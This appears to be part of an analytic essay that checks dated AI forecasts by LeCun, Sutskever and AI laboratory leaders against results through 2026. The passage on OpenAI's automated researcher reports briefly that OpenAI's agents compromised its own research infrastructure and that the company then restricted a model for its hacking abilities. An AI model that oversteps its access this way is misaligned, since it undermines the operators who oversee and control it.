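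The last step is planning. A world model is a predictor that takes actions into account. Before acting, a system that has one searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. LeCun says a pure language model does not search this way because it produces one word after another. He grants that newer systems generate many candidate answers and choose the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search and thinks systems should search among abstract descriptions rather than words.

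Some steps in this argument are more convincing than others. Models trained mostly on text are indeed weaker with images, and most errors in Google's test of easy questions came from visual perception. LeCun also argues that developers can train a model on common questions but never on the endless variety of unusual ones, where it will suddenly look stupid. Results from the same test fit this claim, since the best models scored lower when they had to answer close variants of a question consistently.

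LeCun's claim about planning is weaker. To predict text about software or chess well, a network may have to form some model of the program or the board. His argument doesn't show that such a model must be too poor to plan with, and coding agents already carry out long sequences of steps. They also test their code as they go, so they can often find out what an action does instead of predicting it. Testing works much less well when an action is hard or impossible to undo, as when a robot drops a glass.

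### LeCun's dated claims

LeCun's best-known forecast is that language models will be "largely obsolete" within five years. The phrase goes back at least to April 2025, when it appeared in a Newsweek article that *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025) reproduces, but it is the magazine's summary of his view. In the quotation that follows, LeCun made a much more cautious forecast, that if he and his colleagues could make their approach work in three to five years, they would have a much better paradigm for systems that reason and plan. He gave Bloomberg the five-year figure again in June 2026, which moved the deadline from April 2030 to June 2031. Under the rule for moved dates, a scorer should keep both deadlines.

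| LeCun's claim | When he made it | Due | Testable by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models largely obsolete | April 2025, again in June 2026 | April 2030, then June 2031 | No |
| Language models with more synthetic data and RL will never reach superintelligence | December 2025 | No date | Only if events refute it |
| At best "on a good path" to human-level AI within five years | April 2026 | April 2031 | Only if events refute it |
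| A general method for training world models on many kinds of data | May 2026 | May 2027 | Yes |
| Demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare | May 2026 | May to November 2027 | Yes |
| The industry recognizes the change of paradigm | May 2026 | Early 2027 | Yes, given a definition of "the industry" |
| No general, reliable agents without world models | July 2026 | No date | Yes, given a threshold for "reliable" |
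| No fully self-driving cars or household robots | July 2026 | No date | Yes, as a forecast for 2027 |

In December 2025 LeCun made clear that his objection covers RL as well as pretraining. On a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025), he listed bigger language models, synthetic data, thousands of human trainers and new versions of RL, and said of the whole plan, "It's just never going to work." He was denying claim D, that scaling today's methods is enough for AGI. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't contradict his prediction, which has no deadline.

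Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that on April 1, 2026, LeCun called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." But he said that even with an alternative method, researchers might at best be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI, and that they would almost certainly find it harder than they expected. This makes the Newsweek forecast harder to interpret, because a method that is only starting to look promising in 2031 would have to replace language models at about the same time.

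The word "obsolete" could mean that language models disappear, that something else becomes the core of the best systems, or that researchers lose interest in them. Only the second meaning seems both bold and plausible. LeCun considers language models useful products and wants to keep a language interface on top of a system that thinks in another way. He is also promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for countries and institutions to train a shared open foundation model on their own data. The project responds to the spread of AI assistants, which is consistent with his expecting them to last.

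#### Claims due in 2027

The forecast with the nearest deadline, that the industry will recognize the change of paradigm by early 2027, appears in the description of a podcast episode, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). If "the industry" means the companies that build frontier models, there is little sign of this with a few weeks left, because language models still lead the main capability indexes and their developers are building larger ones. Video Highlight's summary suggests that the forecast instead means that robotics firms and other industries with real-world data are finding language models inadequate. That would be much easier to fulfill, and many proponents of scaling would accept it.

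The two research forecasts from May are better tests of LeCun's program. A published method that trains world models on video, industrial sensors and medical data with little adjustment would satisfy the forecast for May 2027. The other forecast is that the demonstrations will come by November 2027. Because prepared robot demonstrations are common, a strict scorer would want outsiders to see the system succeed on tasks it hadn't practiced.

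At RAISE, LeCun said that language models can pass the bar exam, but nobody has a domestic robot or a level-five car, which drives itself anywhere that a person could. He was describing the present. If his examples are treated as forecasts for the end of 2027, the car is the better test, because cars already exist and lack only the driving intelligence, while a household robot could also fail because of its hardware. Neither example separates LeCun from Marcus or Brooks, who expect the same. A level-five car might also turn out to run on a world model, in which case LeCun would have a good claim to be right about the method and wrong only about the date.

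LeCun's statement about agents concerns the frontier models more directly. The Next Web reports that he said in July 2026 that there would be no "generalized reliable agentic systems" without world models. He had said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which might make them dangerous. The false tip that Claude gave the Philadelphia police is the kind of failure he had in mind. But agents also finish much longer tasks than they did a year ago, so whether his forecast holds depends on what counts as reliable. One possible threshold is a 99 percent success rate, without human correction, on varied, day-long office tasks that the agent hasn't seen before. If language-model agents reached that by the end of 2027 without a separate world model, it would be strong evidence against LeCun's claim.

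The Next Web also notes that LeCun has a commercial interest in these forecasts. In the same interview, he said that the laboratories would have to raise prices and cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion". This prediction is close to Marcus's view, but it allows for so many outcomes that it will be hard to prove wrong.

### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun's company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, aims to build systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan, as Smith (2025) reported before the launch. As of December 2026, its public record is mostly theory. LeCun said at RAISE that his V-JEPA models can detect physically impossible events in a video. This is evidence of learned physics, but he began the V-JEPA work at Meta, before AMI Labs existed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers by researchers around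 him in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remained brittle.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026), published in August, noted that the theory papers came without model weights or demonstrations. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave these estimates:

- The company's first public product, model or interface for developers will come in May 2028, with an 80 percent range from March 2027 to January 2031.
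- There is a 15 percent chance that a world model from AMI will beat frontier language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028.

The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may be why they rank AMI last among comparable start-ups. The estimates still look reasonable given what the company has announced. LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. In September an AMI vice president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI's exclusive partnership with the healthcare company Nabla could produce useful work that the public never sees.

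The benchmark forecast is useful because either result would be evidence about LeCun's approach. Suppose a believer in that approach had given the event a 50 percent chance, compared with the forecast's 15 percent. If it happened, the odds in favor of LeCun's view would rise by a factor of 50/15, or 3.3. If it didn't, they would fall by a factor of 85/50, or 1.7. A failure would count for less because AMI might not have tried. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch that world models complement language models rather than replace them, so the company has little reason to compete with them directly. His remark is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's forecast that language models will become obsolete.

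LeCun's clearest result against scale came from research he published with Randall Balestriero on October 29, 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports their finding that a small, "well-fed" model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the view that the kind of data a model learns from can matter more than its size. It is much weaker evidence that the small model could replace the large one, because a better picture of the world is useful only if the system can act on it. The result probably doesn't meet FutureSearch's conditions, which require AMI itself to release a system and compare it with frontier models in a way that outsiders recognize.

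World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, may be a harder test for LeCun than the language-model laboratories. It also builds world models, but with the generative approach that LeCun told the RAISE audience "does not work in the real world". World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, reports that its performance improves with more training compute, and predicts that this will continue. If a scaled-up generative model like Atlas became good at guiding robots, LeCun would be right that AI needs world models but wrong about how to build them.

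The evidence for that is thin so far. Atlas can produce a minute of video that stays consistent as the camera moves, but a video can look right without being an accurate prediction. LeCun complains that video generators invent plausible details. A good test would be to show Atlas the start of a real event, such as a stack of boxes beginning to tip, and compare its continuation with what happened.

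### LeCun and the mathematics results

In the May 2026 podcast, according to Video Highlight, LeCun said that language models are good at mathematics because their strengths lie in fields where language is the medium of reasoning. Proofs and programs consist of symbols and involve no sensor data, so success with them is little evidence of how well a model would control a robot in a kitchen.

This answer is better than it may seem, because it follows from an argument he had been making for years. Williams (2026) mentions an example in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, and in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one. A system that can reason about those equations doesn't necessarily know how to carry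 a full cup of coffee.

LeCun also made the riskier claim that models, in the summary's words, "struggle with creative aspects" of mathematics. He said this before the October manuscripts and the November Riemann proof. The claim is hard to maintain as stated now that AI has made progress on hundreds of open problems. He could still say that Alpöge supplied the creative direction, or that the models combined known ideas on a large scale, but he would then have to define "creative" before the next result.

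The autumn results also weaken LeCun's remarks about search. He described a classic recipe for intelligence in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them. A language model working with Lean fits that description, even though the model proposes its steps in text. If this "very primitive" search can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling it primitive doesn't show where it will fail, though LeCun may be right that searching among abstract descriptions would be more efficient.

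His expectations of what AI will contribute to science have also been only partly right. He told Manyika that AI would remain a tool for a long time, working like a research student whose adviser chooses the problem. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude fits this fairly well, although Claude outpaced Alpöge near the end, which is unusual for a student. OpenAI's October manuscripts fit less well because the model worked mostly from single prompts, though people still chose the problems.

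### The Sutskever interview

Sutskever's forecasts come mainly from a November 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that AI researchers tried new ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Now, he said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever attributed the age of scaling to companies' incentives. Pretraining was a low-risk way to spend money because more compute, more data and a larger network reliably gave a better model, while research offered no such guarantee. So everyone did the same thing, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas. He thinks the finite supply of pretraining data will run out, and that companies will then need a different form of pretraining, or RL, or something else.

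Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared two competitive programming students. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also design RL tasks with public tests in mind, which would raise test scores faster than usefulness.

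Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. He answered LeCun's point that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours by saying that children already see well enough to drive at five. But he argues that evolution had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming, and they still learn both from few examples. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general. He thinks part of it may be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an internal sense of whether things are going well, which lets a learner correct a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the final result.

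The mathematics results of 2026 don't refute Sutskever's claim, which is about how much practice a learner needs, not how skilled it eventually becomes. A model can surpass every mathematician after more practice than a person could fit into many lifetimes. The fourth task in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, comes closer to testing the claim. An even better test would be whether a system could join an unfamiliar company and become useful in a few months, as a new employee does.

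Sutskever hopes to build a system like a very able fifteen-year-old, which knows little at first but can learn any occupation by doing it. He thinks the term AGI is misleading, because no person starts out able to do every job. Asked in November 2025 when such a system would exist, he answered "5 to 20" years, which implies that none will appear in 2026 or 2027. He didn't attach a probability to the range. If a frontier company released such a system in 2027, he would have been clearly wrong about the date, and also about the method if the company had built it by scaling the current one.

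#### The clarification

In the interview, Sutskever said that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", but that it would "continue to improve". Many listeners heard only the first part. Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified on X that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. That is partly right, since "won't stall" is hard to square with "peter out", but his main idea was the same both times.

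The clarification commits Sutskever to claim C (the whole package keeps improving models quickly), or at least to steady improvement, while he still denies claim D. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't count against his forecast, but it counts only slightly in its favor, because nearly every proponent of scaling also expected it. Revenue can't settle whether he is right, because he told Patel that even companies whose progress had stalled could earn "a stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits.

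Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, hasn't yet given outsiders a way to check his alternative. In the interview he claimed "quite good progress" over the previous year but wouldn't describe the ideas behind it. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was spending more on experiments in a year than the start-up had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their compute among many projects and products, and that new ideas seldom need the most compute. Researchers built AlexNet, the image recognition system that began the deep learning boom, on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. LeCun told Manyika that industry researchers who don't publish can easily fool themselves, and that a handful of people working in secret won't solve a problem this hard.

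### Testing the hundredfold claim

Sutskever's most quoted forecast is that if you "just 100x the scale", everything would be different but not transformed. Despite the number, scoring this forecast requires knowing what grows a hundredfold, from what starting point, and what "transformed" means.

Sutskever said "now the scale is so big", so he was talking about the scale of late 2025, when the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred times that is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 onward, they would reach it in about 2.9 years, around the middle of 2028. Measuring from GPT-4, which was more than two years old when he spoke, would give a much earlier date, since 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough and a single run on OpenAI's 400,000 planned GPUs could exceed that in 2027.

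Sutskever could also have meant the scale of pretraining alone, the recipe he had just described. By rough estimates, GPT-6 Astra's pretraining may have used anywhere from slightly less compute than GPT-4.5's to nearly four times as much. On this reading the scale-up has barely begun, and it may never happen, because a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times as much text, and Sutskever himself says that text is running out. His forecast would then be about a model that nobody can build without a new source of data.

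On a strict reading of Sutskever's forecast, scale means a training run a hundred times larger than those of late 2025, and "transformed" means that the model learns and generalizes as dependably as a person. Nobody has made such a run, so results from 2026 can't settle the forecast. Both sides would expect a smaller increase not to transform anything. It is too early to count the forecast as correct, and it remains open until at least 2028.

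**On a loose reading**, scale means everything companies now spend compute on, and "transformed" refers to abilities that informed people had thought were many years away. The forecast did badly in 2026 by this reading, because training runs grew by much less than a hundredfold and mathematics changed anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. If a smaller increase is enough to transform a field, a hundredfold increase should be too.

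Sutskever can reasonably argue that something other than scale caused the change. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, and OpenAI hasn't explained what produced its model for mathematics. If new ideas caused most of the gains, he was right that the age of research had returned, but the companies he described as short of ideas seem to have found some without leaving the current approach. "Everything" is also a strong word. The models still did poorly at designing evaluations and judging arguments, so at most AI transformed some fields and not others.

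### Whether RL and test-time compute count as scaling

Proponents argue that scaling has not ended, because companies still buy more chips and still get better models, and have only changed how they use the chips. Models now use compute to practice during reinforcement learning and to think for longer at test time. Proponents count both as scaling because both improve as spending grows.

Sutskever partly agreed. He told Patel that companies had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, which he described as a different type of scaling. But he wouldn't choose the word "scaling" himself, and would rather ask whether a company is using its compute in the most productive way. If someone finds a new way of training, he said, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call that scaling or just using one's resources.

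Because "scaling" is ambiguous, both sides could claim the same success in 2027. Proponents could credit it to scaling because it used more compute, even if it also depended on an idea nobody has had yet, and skeptics could credit it to research because it used a new technique. Sutskever said that companies loved the pretraining recipe because they knew in advance that they would get something for their money. His account suggests a fairer rule, which is to call spending "scaling" only when a developer can predict its results from smaller runs, and to call the rest research.

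Under this rule, RL was probably research when developers first used it to build reasoning models. It becomes scaling once someone can use a curve from small runs to predict the result of a large one. In November 2025, Patel knew of no such clean relationship for the newer methods. METR's time horizon isn't one, because it tracks progress over time, not as a function of compute. The laboratories may have such curves and keep them private.

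RL also becomes expensive to scale once a company spends as much compute on it as on pretraining, because another hundredfold increase in RL then multiplies total compute by about 50. If the talk Sutskever had heard on Twitter was right, companies passed that point before the 2026 models appeared, and the next hundredfold increase in RL will be about as hard to pay for as the one he doubted.

Sutskever also said that a value function should make RL more efficient, but that anything a developer can do with one is also possible without it, "just more slowly". This weakens the contrast between research and scale, because for value functions at least, more compute can replace a better method. He doesn't think the same is true of generalization, and his disagreement with the proponents depends on whether he is right about that.

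## What laboratory leaders predicted

Sutskever said that AI companies were short of ideas. The people who run the largest of those companies disagree, and they make two kinds of claim. One is that returns to scale continue, which covers claims A to C (lower loss, abilities worth the cost and fast overall progress). The other is that AI will have a particular ability by a given date. Leaders often make both claims in the same interview, but the claims need separate scoring, because a model can improve as its maker expected and still reach a named ability years after the predicted date.

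### Statements that scaling still pays

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, a week before Sutskever's interview appeared. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that day that the team had achieved a "drastic jump" in pretraining, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over, and that there were "no walls in sight". No leader has stated claim B much more plainly. As evidence, Google showed the finished model's benchmark results, but it published neither the training compute nor the loss. Vinyals also credited improvements in post-training, and cleaner data or a better design could have improved pretraining without making it larger.

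Hassabis was more cautious on his company's podcast the following month. He accepted that returns might be diminishing, but complained that people heard this as "no returns", when there is a lot of room between exponential progress and none. The dispute with Marcus is still over whether the returns justify the price.

In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also rejected the idea that scaling was dead. He said the company had spent the previous half year strengthening its pretraining. That suggests OpenAI had neglected pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning models, which fits the small size of GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next September, it credited pretraining, RL and alignment research together and gave no figures for how much each contributed.

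xAI and Anthropic made a different claim, that RL now scales too. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported smooth gains from an RL run with more than ten times the compute of its earlier ones. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training time, as it had in pretraining. Patel had known of no such relationship three months earlier. OpenAI had shown a curve of this kind in September 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1, but left the numbers off the compute axis.

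A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If one tenfold increase raises a score from 40 to 50, the next should raise it to 60. The companies can presumably use such curves to plan their spending, so RL would count as scaling under the rule suggested by Sutskever's account. Outsiders can't check the slope, or whether it holds on tasks that a computer can't grade.

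Spending is better evidence of what laboratory leaders believe than their remarks on podcasts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, a sum that makes little sense unless its leaders believe claim C. But Anthropic bought less compute than Amodei's own forecasts seemed to justify. He explained to Patel in February that if he bought enough for a trillion dollars in revenue and the revenue fell somewhat short, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. His uncertainty about the date was large enough to affect the budget, though it was less apparent in his speeches.

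### Dates and results

| Forecast | Made by | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any one person | Musk, April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| First agents "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | Altman, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed; partly true since |
| AI writes 90 percent of code | Amodei, March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed; true of Anthropic's own code a year later |
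| AI matching Nobel laureates in most fields | Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, but unlikely |
| AGI in five to ten years | Hassabis, March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Systems that can find novel insights | Altman, June 2025 | 2026 | True, at least in mathematics |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |
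| AI superhuman at anything digital | Musk, August 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 | Musk, November 2026 | January to February 2027 | Open |

Altman hedged both of his forecasts, with "may" for the agents and "likely" for the novel insights.

### Amodei on code and on Nobel laureates

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed. Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025 at the software conference Dreamforce, saying it was already true within Anthropic and at some companies working with it.

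Anthropic's later figures cast doubt on that defense. Press accounts of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* from June 2026 put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent. The figure passed 90 percent only in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), and it covered contributions made in September. So in October 2025 Amodei was either counting differently or describing only some teams. The filing deserves more trust than his conference remark because investors can sue over false statements in it.

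On the most generous reading, the forecast came true a year late at the company that makes the tool. Amodei had spoken of code in general, and one company's share is weak evidence about banks, hospitals or anyone else who writes software.

According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, Infobae reported in October 2026 in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of that code, people wrote the other 10 percent, which would be over four and a half times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. That is hard to believe. Claude's share is probably closer to 98 percent, or else the two figures count different things. Either way, Anthropic's models haven't improved 45 times as fast, so much of the extra code must be worth less than the code of 2024.

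Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was 26 percent in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and under 1 percent in February, according to the company's own post. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The gap between writing nine tenths of the code and leading a quarter of the research helps correct the original forecast, which many listeners took to mean that programmers would have nothing left to do. Amodei had said in the same talk that they would still specify what to build.

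In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so the forecast was too vague to be proved wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a firmer forecast, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

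By February 2026, Amodei was telling Patel he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three years, and that he was 90 percent confident it would take no more than ten. The midpoint of the shorter range is early 2028, which moved his earlier date by about a year. He also attached probabilities this time, which makes the newer forecast much easier to score.

The older forecast comes due in only a few months. The Riemann proof suggests that AI may already meet the standard in mathematics, at least with a mathematician guiding it. But "most disciplines" includes biology, chemistry and economics, which have no comparable result, and the best agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person an afternoon. European reporters have since found a newer forecast in the same filing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's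 statement that a drastic acceleration of progress through AI is "imminent", which cannot be scored without a date.

### OpenAI on agents and automated research

Altman wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. Coding agents came into wide use in 2025, but few companies could point to a material change in their output, which was the part of the forecast an outsider could have checked.

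Sam Altman set more precise goals on October 28, 2025, saying that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

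Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is a serious weakness in OpenAI's claim, particularly because Altman had spoken of an "intern" in less exact terms a year earlier. However, OpenAI published some of the measurements and added more on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports most of the additions.

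| Measure at OpenAI, 2026 | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent use per day at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
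| Agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |

The success rates are the most informative rows, but they don't quite match the definition. They cover tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. They also count only unaided successes, which is stricter than "under human direction". In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so the claim is plausible for well-defined tasks, but outsiders can't confirm from these numbers that it holds for tasks of a few days.

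OpenAI cautioned that the rise in the rate since March doesn't measure model improvement alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Learning which tasks suit an agent would raise the rate even if the models stayed the same, while attempting more ambitious tasks would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

Spending depends on prices as well as on how much researchers use agents. The October median of $2,400 was 62 percent above September's, which implies about $1,500 for September and more than a doubling since mid-August. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noticed that spending began to climb steeply in late July and guessed that employees had just received the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

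The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays has misled some readers. It adds up the running time of all agents, including the many that run in parallel and those whose work nobody uses. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI reported that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what its agents did. Falling demand for technical help inside OpenAI may be better evidence. Fewer employees were asking for help in a main support channel, and one team had stopped holding sessions for colleagues with broken experiments because attendance fell.

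In the November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount to keep their coding agents. However, in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The agents of late 2026 are far better than the tools in that experiment, but people can still misjudge how much agents help them.

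#### The automated researcher of March 2028

Based on published success rates, the odds of unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85 between March and October, or 2.9-fold. On four-to-eight-hour tasks they rose 3.6-fold. As a rough projection, if the odds kept multiplying at those rates until March 2028, agents would succeed about 92 percent of the time on both kinds of task.

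That would still fall short of a researcher. A project that needs twenty such tasks in a row, each with a 92 percent chance of success, would succeed without help about 19 percent of the time, unless the agent noticed its failures and tried again. The projection also rests on two measurements and a changing mix of tasks. It suggests that OpenAI's date is possible if agents get better at catching their own mistakes and deciding what to try next. The company has published little evidence of such improvement.

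The definition of an automated researcher may also have softened. In Harvey's account, the researcher handled whole projects autonomously, but OpenAI now describes it as working "under human supervision". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI could call an agent an automated researcher if people choose the question and approve the result but the agent does everything in between, so a scorer should settle the definition before 2028.

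A pause in training could delay the date without showing whether the method works. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. RL on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. In August the company restricted Astra further because of its hacking abilities. Compute allocated to Astra-class RL fell 59 percent in a week, though researchers moved most of it to other models. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it or a government halted training, the forecast will still have failed, but that failure would be poor evidence for claim D's opponents, who say today's methods can't get there.

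### Hassabis on AGI and missing ideas

Hassabis has given later dates than his rivals and has changed them less. In March 2025 he told reporters in London that AI matching all human cognitive abilities would probably emerge in five to ten years. AI Forecast Ledger still lists that forecast as pending. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he put the chance at about 50 percent by the end of the decade. This is slightly more optimistic than the 2025 forecast if 2030 is near the early end of his range.

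He also says more than most leaders about what must come from new ideas. On the company podcast, he said that Google DeepMind spends about half its effort on scaling and half on innovation, and that he expects AGI to need both. At an Axios event that December, he called scaling at least a key component of the final system and possibly all of it. His statements are therefore weak evidence for claim D. If AGI arrives after one more breakthrough as large as the transformer, Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever could all say they expected it.

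In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that within five to ten years AI might be able both to solve an important scientific conjecture and to come up with one. The first part has largely happened in under two years, although Claude needed a mathematician's guidance for the Riemann hypothesis. Coming up with a conjecture is the better test of what Hassabis thinks is missing, because a conjecture is valuable only if experts find it worth years of work, and no computer can check that.

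### Musk's moving dates

Musk's April 2024 forecast for around the end of 2025 rested mainly on hardware growth. He said that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year, and more likely tenfold every nine months, and that many software breakthroughs were coming too. Marcus quotes this reasoning in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, alongside the offer of a bet.

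The forecast overestimated hardware growth. Tenfold growth every nine months would have multiplied the supply by about 170 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a recent year would give only about fivefold growth over the same 20 months. If that estimate is even roughly right for 2024 and 2025, the forecast was wrong about hardware, however "smarter" is defined.

Musk has since named new dates. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. On August 31 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The forecasts aren't identical, and the last one leaves out physical work. But the time remaining until his deadline fell only from about 20 months in April 2024 to 16 months in August 2026, although 28 months had passed. If he had been right about the outcome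 and only slightly wrong about the speed, the deadline should be much closer by now.

Musk has also pushed back the dates for his own product. In August 2025 he expected Grok 5 by the end of that year, but by November he had postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. According to the International Business Times UK, he admitted on November 10, 2026, that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Of the forecasts still open, this one comes due first, around February 10, 2027.

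The forecast that Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 is one of the easiest to score, because Opus 5.5 will not change. The score could come from an independent tester such as Artificial Analysis, using its overall rating of the released version of Grok 5. The forecast fails if the model isn't out by the deadline. Success would be weak evidence about scaling, since a company can be expected to pass a rival's older model eventually. It would be more interesting if Grok 5 fell short and SpaceXAI disclosed training it with far more compute than its competitors used.

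### Interest and inside knowledge

Every person in this section gains from optimism. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A leader with such a plan has to forecast that it will succeed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

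Companies' interests don't always push them toward optimistic forecasts, though. Anthropic warned the same investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown in the same week that the company celebrated its faster research. A company gains little from asking for rules that would slow its own product, so Pachocki's forecast of rapid progress is more credible than it would be in a sales presentation, although a skeptic may answer that talk of danger also advertises the technology's power.

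The other reply is that leaders know things outsiders don't. In *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's figures, a member of the team wrote that AI improving AI could become the largest source of progress within a few years, but that by default only a few laboratories would see it happen. Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure the abilities of public models, so even good outside evidence lags behind what a laboratory is running internally.

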